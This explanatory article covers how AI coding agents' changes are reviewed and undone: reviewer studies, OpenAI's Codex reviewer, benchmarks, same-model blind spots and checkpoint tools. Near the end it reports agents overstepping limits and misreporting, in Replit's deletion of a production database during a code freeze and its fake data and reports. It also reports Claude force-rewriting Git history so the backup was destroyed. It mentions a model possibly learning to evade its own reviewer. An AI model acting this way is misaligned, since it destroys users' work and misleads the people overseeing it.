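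The mention of AI made no detectable difference. It changed the author's competence rating by -0.03 (95% confidence interval -0.13 to +0.06) on a standardized scale where 1 is roughly the usual spread of the ratings. But a senior label raised the competence rating by 0.18 and the rating of the code itself by 0.15.

Earlier experiments did find a penalty for AI. Butler and colleagues describe one experiment at a large Chinese technology company, where reviewers rated engineers who used AI as 9% less competent. The penalty came almost entirely from reviewers who hadn't adopted AI themselves. This is consistent with the Microsoft result, since 97.8% of the participants there used AI to write code. In another experiment, reviewers rejected more patches when they were labeled as machine-written, but the machine had supposedly worked alone, with no human author to answer for the result.

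Some of the Microsoft engineers may not have noticed the label, and the researchers didn't check whether they had. The experiment also measured ratings and numbers of comments, not how many bugs people found. Three of the four pieces of code contained deliberate bugs, but some participants left no comments on them, so partway through the researchers began requiring at least one. The result suggests that an "AI" label doesn't make experienced AI users harsher, but it gives no reason to think that the label makes them more careful.

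Asking reviewers whether they read a diff closely is also not a good way to find out, because people are poor judges of what they look at. Butler and colleagues cite eye-tracking research in which every participant looked at the author's picture on a pull request, but only 2% reported doing so.

The order of the files also matters. GitHub lists changed files alphabetically, and reviewers tend to start at the top. *First Come First Served* (2022) describes an experiment in which participants reviewed a change to five files without being told that two of them contained a bug. One group saw one buggy file first and the other last. For the second group, these two files were swapped, so any difference in how often people found the same bug would be due to its position.

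The work also covered pull requests from 138 Java projects. *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process* (Bagirov, Derakhshanfar and Kalina, 2023) cites earlier findings that, in open-source projects, files lower in the list are less likely to receive attention, so reviewers are more likely to miss their defects. The paper reports the same pattern of comments in reviews of IntelliJ IDEA, a commercial programming tool. Comments alone don't prove that attention ran out, because a reviewer who sees the same problem in five files may mention it only in the first.

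Changing the order of files in a pull request seems to help reviewers. *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025) describes a test with 29 expert reviewers in which a different order led to 23% more comments than the alphabetical one. Reviewers also got better at identifying the files that needed attention. Reordering files would be an easy improvement for agents' pull requests. GitHub currently lists files alphabetically, so a deleted balance check may well appear near the top if it is in `account.py` but near the bottom if it is in `withdraw.py`.

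The evidence on the size of a change is weaker because it comes from observing ordinary projects. Nachuma and Zibran found that larger agent pull requests are merged less often. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) cites research that found the share of useful comments falls as a change touches more files. But large changes may also be riskier or worse explained, which could explain both findings. A proper test would put the same bug into a short diff and a long one and compare how many reviewers found it in each.

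### Code that the diff doesn't show

Even a patient reviewer can miss a fault if the diff contains only half of it. Suppose an agent changes how the original `withdraw` deals with a customer who asks for too much:

```
@@ -2,6 +2,6 @@ def withdraw(balance, amount):
     if amount <= 0:
         raise ValueError("amount must be positive")
     if amount > balance:
-        raise ValueError("insufficient funds")
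+        return None
     balance = balance - amount
     return balance
```

The check is still there, and the function still refuses to pay out. Many programmers would consider this a matter of taste. But another file, which the agent didn't touch, contains this function:

```
def transfer(source, target, amount):
    source.balance = withdraw(source.balance, amount)
    target.balance = target.balance + amount
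```

Before the change, an attempt to transfer too much stopped at the second line with an error. Now `withdraw` returns `None`, the program stores that as the source's balance, and the third line pays the money to the target anyway. Nothing in the diff is wrong by itself, and more context lines wouldn't reveal the problem because `transfer` is in a different file. Even for the changed lines, the text a reviewer sees on screen can differ from what a machine will execute.

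Farrag measured how often reviewers bring in this kind of knowledge. His program looked up the names in 92,042 comments that people had written on agents' pull requests in 2,034 projects. It found that 6.5% of the comments referred to something that already existed outside the change. For example, one reviewer of a documentation change recommended a function from a file that the pull request hadn't touched.

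Comments that mentioned something outside the change were more common in larger projects. For every tenfold increase in the number of code files, the odds that a comment did so rose by a factor of 1.35 (95% interval 1.15 to 1.59). For example, if 6% of comments did so in a project with 300 code files, about 8% would in one with 3,000. The trend was clearest between small and mid-sized projects, and Farrag could conclude little about the largest ones.

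Farrag found a similar pattern for human pull requests in 1,845 of the same projects, and no robust difference between human and agent pull requests. One might expect agents to need more of these pointers than people, because an agent works from whatever part of the project it has read. They may not partly because many agent pull requests come from developers who know the project well and can correct the agent before anybody else sees its work.

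The 6.5% figure is probably too low, because the program misses references that don't use an exact name. More importantly, the program counts what reviewers mentioned, not what they should have. A reviewer who approves the `return None` change without thinking of `transfer` leaves no comment for the program to find. The study shows that reviewers sometimes look beyond the diff, but not how many faults they miss when they don't.

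To catch the fault in `transfer`, a reviewer has to search the project for every call to `withdraw` and read how the result is used. This takes a few minutes for one function but could take most of a day for a pull request that changes thirty, and few people who now have twice as many reviews to do will spend that time. A model reviewer can do the tedious work of finding the callers, although finding them is easier than judging whether they still work.

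## How a model reviewer inspects a change: OpenAI's Codex reviewer

A model reviewer is a language model that reads a proposed change and comments on it. On GitHub, many pull requests written by agents already have only agents as recorded reviewers. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI built a reviewer into Codex and how programmers respond to its comments. The paper's figures come from OpenAI, which sells the product, and cover models from 2025.

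### What the reviewer receives and returns

OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK* contains a script for teams that want to run the reviewer themselves. The script downloads the project as it would look after the merge and computes a unified diff with five lines of context. It gives the model this diff, a list of the changed files and short instructions to report only problems that the pull request introduces and to avoid trivial remarks. The model can also open any other file in the project.

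The model answers with a list of findings in a fixed format. For the `withdraw` edit that adds logging and drops the balance check, a finding might look like this:

```
{
  "title": "Restore the balance check",
  "body": "transfer() doesn't check the balance, so an account with 50 can now pay out 500.",
  "confidence_score": 0.9,
  "priority": 1,
  "code_location": {
    "absolute_file_path": "/home/ana/bank/account.py",
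    "line_range": { "start": 4, "end": 4 }
  }
}
```

The priority runs from 0, the most urgent, to 3. According to OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub*, the hosted version of the reviewer posts only findings with priority 0 or 1. The model also gives an overall verdict, either "patch is correct" or "patch is incorrect", with an explanation and a confidence score.

The script attaches every comment to the new version of the file, so the model can't comment directly on deleted lines. To comment on the deleted balance check, it has to pick a surviving line nearby, such as the subtraction on line 4. If it used the check's old line numbers, 4 and 5, the comment would appear beside the subtraction and `log(amount)`. A reader could still understand it there, but in a long file with many edits above the deleted lines, the old numbers might point to unrelated code.

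The script also leaves out the pull request's title and description. OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) says the hosted reviewer compares a pull request's stated intent with the diff. A team that copies the script should probably add the description so its reviewer can do the same.

A developer can also ask for a review before opening a pull request. According to OpenAI's documentation, the Codex harness can review uncommitted changes, a single commit or the difference from another branch.

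### Checking the deletion against the rest of the project

A model or human reviewer that sees only the diff can't tell whether the callers of `withdraw` check the balance themselves. It must either post a warning that may be a false alarm or leave a possibly serious bug unreported.

With access to the repository, the reviewer can search for every call to `withdraw`. If it finds the `transfer` function from the earlier example, which doesn't check the balance, it can report the deletion as a real bug.

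A reviewer that can run code can also call `withdraw(50, 500)` on the code from before and after the edit. The old function raises an error and the new one returns -450. This result doesn't depend on how well the model reads code, but it doesn't show whether the project wants the new behavior, since some banks allow overdrafts.

Trębacz and colleagues had experienced engineers judge the comments that model reviewers made on recent commits from popular open-source projects. Given only the diff and a default prompt, GPT-5 found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. When it could also read the repository and run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. OpenAI then trained GPT-5-Codex specifically for review, and its comments were less likely to be wrong or unimportant.

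In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz says that these comments are hard to assess for someone who doesn't maintain the code. Even on her own code, she several times thought a comment was wrong, then found after an hour's work that Codex was right. The engineers who graded comments on other people's projects may have made the same mistake, in which case some of the "false alarms" were real bugs.

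The repository may also lack information the reviewer needs. Srikanth (2026), in *Custom Code Review rules for Codex*, gives the example of a one-line edit that renames a notification from `rawResponseItem/completed` to `rawResponseItem/done`. The code compiles, but programs elsewhere that listen for the old name stop receiving the notification. OpenAI therefore lets teams record such facts in a file called `AGENTS.md`, which the reviewer reads. For `withdraw`, a team might write that the function must refuse any amount above the balance because the mobile app doesn't check.

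In OpenAI's test of these rules, reviewers with the rules made 98% of the comments the rules required, compared with 58.3% for the reviewer without them. A large gain is unsurprising, because the test measured how well reviewers caught violations of rules that the reviewer without them had not seen. Srikanth's warning that broad rules easily produce unnecessary comments may be more useful than these figures.

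### Choosing which findings to post

OpenAI trained the reviewer to leave out some real problems. Its reasoning is that developers stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms, so Trębacz and colleagues accepted a modest loss in the number of faults found. They want each comment to have a high expected value:

value = P(correct) × C(saved) - C(verification) - P(incorrect) × C(false alarm)

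Here P(correct) is the probability that the finding is right, and P(incorrect) that it is wrong. C(saved) is the cost that a correct comment avoids, C(verification) is the cost of checking the comment, and C(false alarm) is the additional damage from a wrong one.

Suppose the missing balance check would create 600 minutes of work if it reached customers. Checking the reviewer's comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20. If the reviewer has seen only the diff and thinks there is a 30% chance of a real bug, the expected value of posting the comment is 0.3 × 600 - 10 - 0.7 × 20 = 156 minutes, so it should post it. Now suppose the reviewer finds a typo in a code comment, where a fix saves 2 minutes, checking takes 2 and a false alarm wastes 5. Even at 95% certainty, the expected value is 0.95 × 2 - 2 - 0.05 × 5 = -0.35 minutes, so the reviewer should not post the comment.

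With these invented numbers, a warning about the balance check would be worth posting at any probability above about 5%. But a reviewer following this rule could be wrong in 19 out of 20 such warnings, and developers would soon ignore it. Because the formula treats each comment separately, the harm assigned to a false alarm has to include the loss of trust in later comments. That harm is hard to estimate, and Trębacz and colleagues call the balance they chose "an opinionated guess". They let developers instruct the reviewer to change it, from reporting only bugs that are certain and critical to reporting everything the model can find.

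False alarms do less harm when automated checks grade a model that OpenAI is training to write code, because no developer has to read them. These checks can also use extra information about the task, whereas a deployed reviewer often has to infer what the author wanted. OpenAI trains the deployed reviewer as a separate task because of these differences, and because a model trained to satisfy a checker may learn habits that help it pass but make later review harder, such as writing overly cautious code.

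### How often authors act on comments

Codex commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by its cloud version. Authors changed the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of the comments on people's pull requests. In OpenAI's own engineering work, authors changed the code in response to 52.7% of all Codex comments. Over 80% of the reactions to its comments were positive.

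About half of the comments therefore led to no change. Some of these comments were presumably wrong, but authors also postpone fixes or decide a real problem is too small to matter. A code change doesn't prove the comment was right either. Trębacz and colleagues say authors often use Codex to make the change, and accepting a harmless suggestion can be quicker than checking whether it was necessary.

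They also report that fewer merged pull requests later needed bug fixes, but give no number. They worry most about over-reliance, and Trębacz says people have begun to treat a clean review as sufficient verification. If the reviewer misses that `transfer` doesn't check the balance, its "patch is correct" verdict could make a person less likely to check the code.

Anthropic's reviewer has several agents look for different kinds of problem, then checks their findings against the code's behavior. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of the company's pull requests with substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% with the tool. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic's engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. This figure isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's, because comments that engineers ignore count against only OpenAI's reviewer.

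### Benchmarks from outside OpenAI

Most benchmarks of model reviewers measure precision and recall. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses the usual definitions, in which precision is the share of the reviewer's findings that match real problems and recall is the share of real problems that the reviewer finds. If a pull request has six problems and a reviewer posts five comments, three of them correct, its precision is 60% and its recall is 50%. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is about 55% in this example.

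Measuring a review tool's accuracy requires deciding what counts as a real problem. *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) counts the problems that developers fix after a review. Its program collects new pull requests from GitHub every day, and by the time of the paper it had judged over 500,000 merged pull requests, covering 18 review tools. A small language model lists a tool's suggestions, lists the problems that the developer fixed afterwards and matches the two lists. Precision is the share of suggestions that match a fix, and recall is the share of fixed problems that the tool had suggested.

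The benchmark can't count a bug that everyone misses. If a tool overlooks the deleted balance check and no person notices it either, the developer doesn't fix it and the tool's recall doesn't fall. Over half of the pull requests showed no human activity after the tool's review. Zhang and colleagues exclude these from the scores because they can't tell whether developers ignored the tool's comments or never read them.

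As a check, experts compared 150 comments with the full diffs, without knowing how the developers had responded, and judged that 60.7% identified real problems. Tools that the experts rated as more accurate also tended to have higher precision in the benchmark, with a rank correlation of 0.69 across 11 tools. Developers' reactions therefore seem to be a reasonable but rough measure of precision. Some of the researchers work for companies that sell review tools, and the paper cites the observation that every vendor that publishes a benchmark wins it.

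Other benchmarks start from known faults. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) has 584 pull requests, each with one known defect and its fix, and measures how often a reviewer finds the defect and how many of its comments are useful. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) turns human reviewers' comments into automated tests. A separate coding agent revises the code using only the model reviewer's comments, and the tests check whether the problem is gone. For `withdraw`, a test could check that `withdraw(50, 500)` produces an error. A vague comment such as "consider edge cases" would probably not lead the coding agent to restore the check, so the reviewer would get little credit for it.

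Model reviewers often have low recall, meaning they miss many of the problems in a change. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) tested reviewers over several rounds of comments and revisions. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had fairly balanced precision and recall, but Qwen3-Max and Kimi-K2 flagged too few problems. Two existing systems for reviewing whole pull requests also had consistently low recall. When a reviewer with low recall makes no comments, that is only weak evidence that the code is sound.

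### Whether the description biases the reviewer

A description can help a reviewer by showing what the author was supposed to do, but a misleading one could make a bad change look intentional. The available evidence is indirect. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested three models as reviewers, with and without the original request. Withholding the request raised the F1 scores of two Gemini 2.5 models by 2.2 and 3.0 percentage points and lowered GPT-5.4's by 0.2. Song didn't test whether these small differences could be due to chance, and the pattern depends on how failed sessions are handled.

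*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) tested how well models could judge whether correct and faulty programs met their requirements. More elaborate prompts didn't reliably improve the reviews, and could make the models criticize correct code more often or defend wrong decisions with persuasive explanations.

Neither study gave reviewers a false description of a change. A direct test could use the same `withdraw` diff twice, described once as "Add logging" and once as "Add logging and remove a duplicate balance check", in a project where no caller makes that check. A reviewer with repository access could disprove the second description by reading `transfer`, but one with only the diff could not check it.

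### When the same model writes and reviews

OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write code and to review it. If the model deleted the balance check because it wrongly assumed that all callers make their own, a reviewer with the same training may make the same assumption and approve the change. Trębacz also suggests that a model might learn to write code in ways that its own reviewer doesn't catch.

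OpenAI replies that checking a change can take much less work than writing it. A change has to work in every case that matters, so a reviewer needs only one failing case to show that it is wrong. For `withdraw`, a single call with an amount above the balance is enough. Running the call also gives the reviewer evidence from outside the model. However, the model still has to generate that call, and a blind spot may prevent it from doing so.

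To test the reply, Trębacz and colleagues varied the limit on how much text the reviewer could generate while looking for known problems in OpenAI's code. Even with a small fraction of the text the writer had used, the reviewer found a large share of the serious problems. But it found more of them in human-written code than in Codex's code, and its performance on Codex's code fell faster as the limit was lowered. Shared blind spots would produce this pattern, though the faults left in Codex's code may simply be harder to find.

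The known problems came from comments that an earlier review model had made and people had confirmed. They could not include a fault that every generation of the reviewer misses, so the experiment supports the claim that checking takes little compute but can't measure how much the reviewer misses. The rates at which authors act on comments don't measure this either, because a missed fault produces no comment. OpenAI concludes from its comparisons that the reviewer is "similarly effective" on both kinds of code, which seems somewhat generous given the gap in recall.

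*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) tested two models on each other's work. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, running in Codex, each wrote solutions to 116 programming problems, and each reviewed both sets before submission. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but couldn't run the code. Calculated from the published pass rates, the numbers of solved problems were:

| Writer | No review | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 |
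|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83 | 98 | 104 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 106 | 96 | 106 |

GPT-5.5 solved 15 more problems after reviewing its own drafts, so a model can catch many of its own mistakes. Claude was the better reviewer of GPT-5.5's drafts, but it also solved 106 problems when it worked alone, so its advantage may come from being better at these problems rather than from having different blind spots. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's drafts, the number of solved problems fell by ten, so at least ten correct programs became wrong after the review. If an agent acts on false alarms, they can break correct code as well as waste a developer's time.

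Song's experiment used 30 pieces of code and text that Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written, with five errors planted in each. One review by the same model in a fresh session and one by another company's model together found 56.7% of the errors, while two fresh-session reviews by the same model found 42.7%. Reviews by different models also overlapped less. Both reviews found 37% to 46% of the errors that either found when the models were different, compared with 52.2% when the model was the same.

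This result gives only limited support for using a second model, because the combination wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model. A weaker outside model did no better than the original one. The same-model reviewer also had the highest score on code, while the outside models did better on documents. More importantly, the experiment used errors planted in the finished work, not the model's own mistakes, so it can't show how often a model overlooks a fault because it made the same wrong assumption while writing. Song's study is a single-author paper without peer review, and its records for the same-model reviews contain no raw model output.

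A different model may still miss the same problems. Song cites a study of more than 350 models by Kim and others, which found that when two models both answered a question wrongly on one set of tests, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If each question had three wrong answers and the models picked among them at random, they would agree 33% of the time. Errors were more strongly correlated among larger and more accurate models. Most of the questions were multiple choice, so the figure may not apply to code review. In the fixed test set that Zhang and colleagues use, 20 review tools together missed only six of 136 problems that experts had listed. But the experts' list is incomplete, and few teams would pay for 20 reviews.

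In *Autonomous Code Review* (2026), models reviewed and tried to correct attempts by another company's model to fix real GitHub issues. Of the 40 attempts that ran to completion, 36 failed hidden tests before the review, and all 36 still failed afterwards. The experiment used only 12 issues, and some of the tests may have required details that the task didn't mention.

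## How Claude Code restores files to an earlier state

A reviewer who finds that an agent has deleted the balance check from `withdraw` will want to restore it, preferably without losing other people's work. A program can undo the edit by applying its diff in reverse or by overwriting the file with an earlier copy. Claude Code uses saved copies. The two methods give the same result if nobody has changed the file since the agent's edit, but can give very different results if somebody has.

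### Reversing the diff

A unified diff contains the removed lines as well as the added ones, so a program can run it backwards by swapping the plus and minus signs and the two halves of each hunk header. GNU `patch` does this with the option `-R`. For the `withdraw` edit, the reversed hunk is:

```
@@ -1,6 +1,7 @@
 def withdraw(balance, amount):
     if amount <= 0:
         raise ValueError("amount must be positive")
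+    if amount > balance:
+        raise ValueError("insufficient funds")
     balance = balance - amount
-    log(amount)
     return balance
```

`patch` searches the current file for the diff's six lines that start with a space or a minus sign, and replaces them with the seven that start with a space or a plus sign. It doesn't change the rest of the file, so if a colleague has rewritten another function a hundred lines further down, her changes remain.

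Now suppose that, before anyone noticed the missing check, she edited `withdraw` itself, changing `log(amount)` to `log(amount, user)` to record who made each withdrawal. The reversed hunk has to remove a line that reads exactly `log(amount)`, which the function no longer contains. The fuzz factor doesn't help, because it lets `patch` ignore context lines at the edges of a hunk but never a line that it has to remove. `patch` therefore rejects the whole hunk, including the two lines that would have restored the balance check, so her edit is kept but customers can still overdraw their accounts.

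A diff without context lines would work better here. It has two hunks. When reversed, the first only inserts the balance check after line 3, so `patch` would apply it and reject only the hunk that removes `log(amount)`. But with no context to compare, `patch` would place the check by line number alone. If somebody had also added a line at the top of the file, the check would end up between `if amount <= 0:` and its `raise`, and Python could not run the file.

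Git's `revert` command undoes a whole commit. In effect it applies the commit's diff in reverse, but it works by merging three versions of the file: the agent's version, the one before it and the current one. Git therefore detects that the missing check and the changed log line are separate matters. If the agent's edit and the colleague's are in separate commits, reverting the agent's commit stops with a conflict and leaves this in the file:

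```
    if amount > balance:
        raise ValueError("insufficient funds")
    balance = balance - amount
<<<<<<< HEAD
    log(amount, user)
=======
>>>>>>> parent of 3f2a91c (Log each withdrawal)
    return balance
```

The check is back. The colleague's line is above the row of equals signs, and the space below is empty because the file had nothing there before the agent's edit. Somebody has to choose between the two versions, delete the markers and finish the revert. This takes a minute, but it is the only automatic method here that restores the check without discarding the colleague's edit or relying on a line number alone.

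### Saving a copy before each edit

Claude Code doesn't need to match any lines, because it restores the whole file. Anthropic's documentation for developers who build on Claude Code describes the process, which goes like this for `withdraw`:

1. The user sends a prompt, such as "log each withdrawal". Each prompt that starts a turn is a restore point.
2. The model calls Write, which writes a whole file, Edit, which replaces a piece of text, or NotebookEdit, which changes a notebook (a document that mixes code with its results).
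3. Before the tool changes `account.py`, Claude Code saves a copy of the file, with all seven lines of the function.
4. The tool makes the change, and the turn continues.
5. If the user later rewinds to that prompt, Claude Code gives each file it modified the contents it had at that point, and deletes each file it created.

In an ordinary session this happens automatically, but developers who run Claude Code from their own programs have to switch it on and have the program store the identifier of each prompt it may want to return to. The results of tool calls also have identifiers, but these don't work as restore points. So if the agent adds the logging in one edit and deletes the balance check in a second edit of the same turn, a rewind can't undo only the second.

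The user opens the rewind menu, which lists the session's prompts, by typing `/rewind` or pressing Escape twice when the input is empty. According to a guide by yurukusa, the menu shows no diff of the changes a restore will discard, and its first option restores both the files and the conversation. Anthropic's page on checkpoints doesn't describe a way to undo a rewind, but a user can commit the current state to Git beforehand. After the rewind, `git diff` then shows what changed in the committed files, and the commit still holds anything the rewind shouldn't have removed.

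Claude Code keeps file copies for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session. When it discards an older checkpoint, it deletes the copies that no other checkpoint uses, but it keeps the first copy of each file, which its VS Code extension uses as the baseline for a diff of the session. By default, it deletes all of a session's copies about 30 days after it last saved one. A rewind after that can fail with the message "No files were restored".

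### What happens to the colleague's line

If the user rewinds to the prompt about logging, Claude Code replaces the six-line function with the seven-line one. This restores the balance check but removes `log(amount, user)`, along with anything else the colleague has changed in `account.py` since the agent's edit. The restore succeeds without a conflict, so nothing alerts the user to the lost work.

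Anthropic's documentation doesn't explicitly address this case. It says that Claude Code normally doesn't capture edits made by hand or in other sessions, "unless they happen to modify the same files as the current session". A rewind leaves alone any file that the agent never edited, but the exception covers the colleague's edit because she changed a file that the agent had changed too. The rewind gives that file the contents it had at the restore point, so she loses her edit.

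A later restore point doesn't help. Suppose that after the colleague's edit, the user sends a second prompt asking the agent to add a comment above the function, and it does. Rewinding to the second prompt removes the comment and keeps `log(amount, user)`, but the balance check is still missing. Rewinding to the first prompt restores the check but removes the colleague's line. The team wants both, but no saved copy has them because they were never in the file together. For two lines of code, it's probably best to retype the check, or to ask the agent to do it and read the diff.

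A user of Cursor, another coding agent, reports losing work this way several times. In *Manually written changes are deleted on composer chat start*, the user describes asking for a change, rejecting it and then editing the code by hand. When the user went back to revise the request, Cursor returned the file to its checkpoint and deleted the manual edits, and the editor's undo command didn't bring them back. This is a single undated complaint about a different product, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs.

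### Changes that a rewind misses

Claude Code saves copies only of files that it changes with its own editing tools. If the agent deletes the balance check with the shell command `sed -i '4,5d' account.py`, which removes lines 4 and 5, Claude Code doesn't save the file first. If the turn contains no other edits, the menu has no option to restore code.

When an agent uses both methods on one file, their order determines what a rewind restores. If the agent adds `log(amount)` with Edit and then deletes the check with `sed`, the saved copy still contains the check, so a rewind undoes both changes. If it runs `sed` first, the copy that Claude Code saves before the Edit call presumably lacks the check already, so a rewind restores the file without it. The baseline for Codex's turn diff has the same weakness.

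Rewinding after a shell command can also leave a mixture of old and new files. For example, if the agent edits `account.py` and then renames it to `accounts.py` with a shell command, a rewind presumably recreates `account.py` and leaves `accounts.py` beside it. The project would then have two versions of `withdraw`, one with the balance check and one without.

Rewinding usually doesn't undo the work of subagents either. A subagent is a second agent that the main one starts for part of a task, and its edits normally don't go into the session's checkpoints, even if it uses the same Edit tool. The exception is a skill (a stored set of instructions) that runs as a subagent in the foreground, because it edits the files during the user's own turn. Checkpoints don't include edits from a background run of `/code-review --fix`, in which Claude Code reviews a change and corrects it, and Anthropic tells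 users to revert those edits with Git.

The third gap is that a rewind deliberately skips links, though it reports how many files it skipped. A symbolic link is a file that points to another path, and a hard link is a second name for the same stored file. If `account.py` is a link to a file that several projects share, restoring it would change the file for all of them. Before version 2.1.216, a rewind followed such links and could write to or delete the linked files. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.215 to v2.1.216 Major Updates* (2026) lists the change among several protections, including one that stops Claude Code from following links to save workflows outside the project.

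This seems the right choice, since failing to restore a file does less harm than overwriting one the user didn't know was involved. But it also affects ordinary projects, because pnpm, a program that installs JavaScript packages, puts files into projects as hard links, and some people keep their settings files in one folder and link to them from elsewhere. The warning gives only a number, so to find out which files still contain the agent's changes, the user has to turn on debug logging before the restore.

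### Restoring files without the conversation

Claude Code keeps separate records of the files and the conversation, and its menu can restore either or both. The function for developers restores only the files.

Restoring only the files suits a user who wants the agent to try again. The model can still read its first attempt and the user's complaint about the balance check, so it has a better chance of getting the next attempt right. But the conversation also still includes the model's message that it added logging, which the restore has removed. If the model then tries to edit the line `log(amount)`, the edit will fail because the line is gone, and the model will have to read the file again.

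When the user restores only the conversation, the balance check is still missing, but the model's context no longer contains the edit that removed it. If the user later asks why `withdraw` allows overdrafts, the model can't tell from the conversation alone that its own edit caused the fault.

Codex's `thread/rollback` only drops recent turns from the model's context. OpenAI's documentation of the method doesn't mention files, so a developer could easily assume that it restores them. According to a code comment in the commit that introduced the method in January 2026, *feat(app-server): thread/rollback API (#8454)*, it changes only the conversation's history and "does not revert local file changes". The client is responsible for reverting those.

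Lin wrote it for a company that planned to add an undo button to its code editor. The editor would restore the files itself, but it needed Codex to remove the same turn from the conversation. If a client calls `thread/rollback` without also restoring the files, the conversation no longer shows the edit to `withdraw`, but the file still lacks a balance check.

The client also needs its own record of what to restore. The method returns the remaining turns, but according to the same commit, Codex doesn't store some interactions, such as command executions. The dropped turns stay in the log on disk, where an auditor can still see that they took place.

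Codex's command-line program once had an `/undo` command that restored files from hidden snapshots but left the conversation unchanged. OpenAI removed it shortly before adding `thread/rollback`.

### Hidden Git repositories

Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, saves the whole project instead of single files. According to Google's *Checkpointing*, it commits to a separate Git repository in the user's home folder each time the user approves a tool that modifies files, so the project's own Git history doesn't change. It also stores the conversation and the tool call that was about to run.

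The `/restore` command returns every file in the project to the snapshot, restores the conversation and presents the same tool call for approval again. If the user restores to the moment before the `withdraw` edit, they see the agent's patch again and can refuse or change it.

Restoring a snapshot of the whole project also undoes changes that shell commands made to its files after the snapshot. However, Google describes taking snapshots only before using tools that modify files, such as `write_file` and `replace`, so a long series of shell commands may not create any new restore points.

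Cline, an open-source coding agent that runs inside code editors, closes this gap by saving a snapshot after every tool use, including commands. If it edits three files in a row, the user gets three restore points. The user could therefore keep a good edit and undo a bad one that followed it in the same turn, which Claude Code's checkpoints can't do. Cline's *Checkpoints* adds that the snapshots include files that the project's own Git repository doesn't track, and that a button next to each snapshot opens a diff of what changed.

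The disadvantage is that a wider snapshot can discard more of other people's work. This is what happens to the colleague's later edit under each method:

| Where the colleague edits | Reverse patch | Claude Code rewind | Restore of the whole project |
|---|---|---|---|
| The `log(amount)` line | Balance check still missing, her edit kept | Check restored, her edit lost | Check restored, her edit lost |
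| Another function in `account.py` | Check restored, her edit kept | Check restored, her edit lost | Check restored, her edit lost |
| A file the agent never edited | Check restored, her edit kept | Check restored, her edit kept | Check restored, her edit lost |

The last column follows from Google's and Cline's statements that a restore returns the project's files to the snapshot. Roo Code, another agent with a hidden repository, comes with a warning that restoring overwrites any unsaved changes in the workspace.

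Whole-project snapshots also take time and disk space. Cline has them on by default but suggests turning them off in very large projects if they slow it down. Gemini CLI has them off by default. Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback* explains that Hermes Agent made them optional in version 2 because most users never roll anything back and the stored snapshots grow over time. That is reasonable for storage, but people usually discover they need a restore point after the damage, when it is too late to turn the feature on.

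Checkpoints help only with mistakes that somebody notices, and only with those confined to the project's files, since a snapshot of the files can't bring back a deleted database. Cline's documentation therefore goes too far when it recommends checkpoints as a replacement for reviewing every change before approving it, on the grounds that "the cost of a mistake drops to nearly zero". If an agent leaves out a balance check, nobody will know to restore a checkpoint until someone reads the diff or a customer overdraws an account. By then the same files may contain weeks of later work, which restoring the checkpoint would also undo.

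### When to commit before a task

Anthropic describes checkpoints as a tool for quick recovery within a session and tells users to keep using version control for permanent history. A checkpoint takes no effort and is enough for a small edit that the user checks straight away.

A Git commit before the task is safer when the agent is likely to run formatters, code generators or scripts, or to hand work to subagents. Git compares the files themselves, so it doesn't matter which tool changed them. A commit is also safer when other people or sessions may edit the same files, or when faults may go unnoticed for a month. Claude Code's auto mode relies on version control for reviewing file edits, but Git can show what an edit removed only if someone has committed the earlier version.

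The user can restore a whole file from a commit, as with a checkpoint. Git can also reverse only the change between two commits. For `withdraw`, the team would need to commit before the agent's turn, after it, and again after the colleague's edit. `git revert` can then undo the agent's work, leaving one line for a person to decide. If the team had only the first commit, restoring `account.py` from it would discard the colleague's edit, as a rewind does.

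Git also has gaps. Projects usually configure it to ignore certain files, such as local settings with passwords, so an ordinary commit leaves them out. If Claude Code changes an ignored file with Edit, it saves the file in a checkpoint, which may be the only copy. For a symbolic link, Git stores only the path to the target, so a shared file outside the project needs its own backup.

An agent that can run Git commands can also destroy commits. In *How I recovered code that Claude lost*, the blogger buildersitch describes asking Claude to remove a file from a project's entire Git history. Claude first created a backup branch, a second line of commits in the same repository. It then ran `git filter-repo` with the `--force` option, which turns off the command's safety checks. The command rewrote every branch, including the backup, and deleted the old commits. The blogger blames this mostly on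 operator error, because the request called for rewriting history and the code existed only on one machine. A copy pushed to GitHub before the task would have survived, because `git filter-repo` rewrites only the local repository.

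## The Replit database deletion: changes that no file diff records

In July 2025, an AI agent deleted the live database of an app that Jason Lemkin was building on Replit, a service that creates and hosts software from requests in ordinary language. Lemkin, an investor who founded the business software community SaaStr, had told the agent not to change anything without his permission. A diff of the project's files could not have shown the loss, because the records were stored in the database.

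### Three days in July

Lemkin had spent more than 100 hours on the app. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* dates the first serious trouble to July 17, when he complained that the agent was covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) puts this a day later. On July 18, Lemkin posted that the agent had deleted the production database, which held the live data, during a code freeze, when nobody may change the software.

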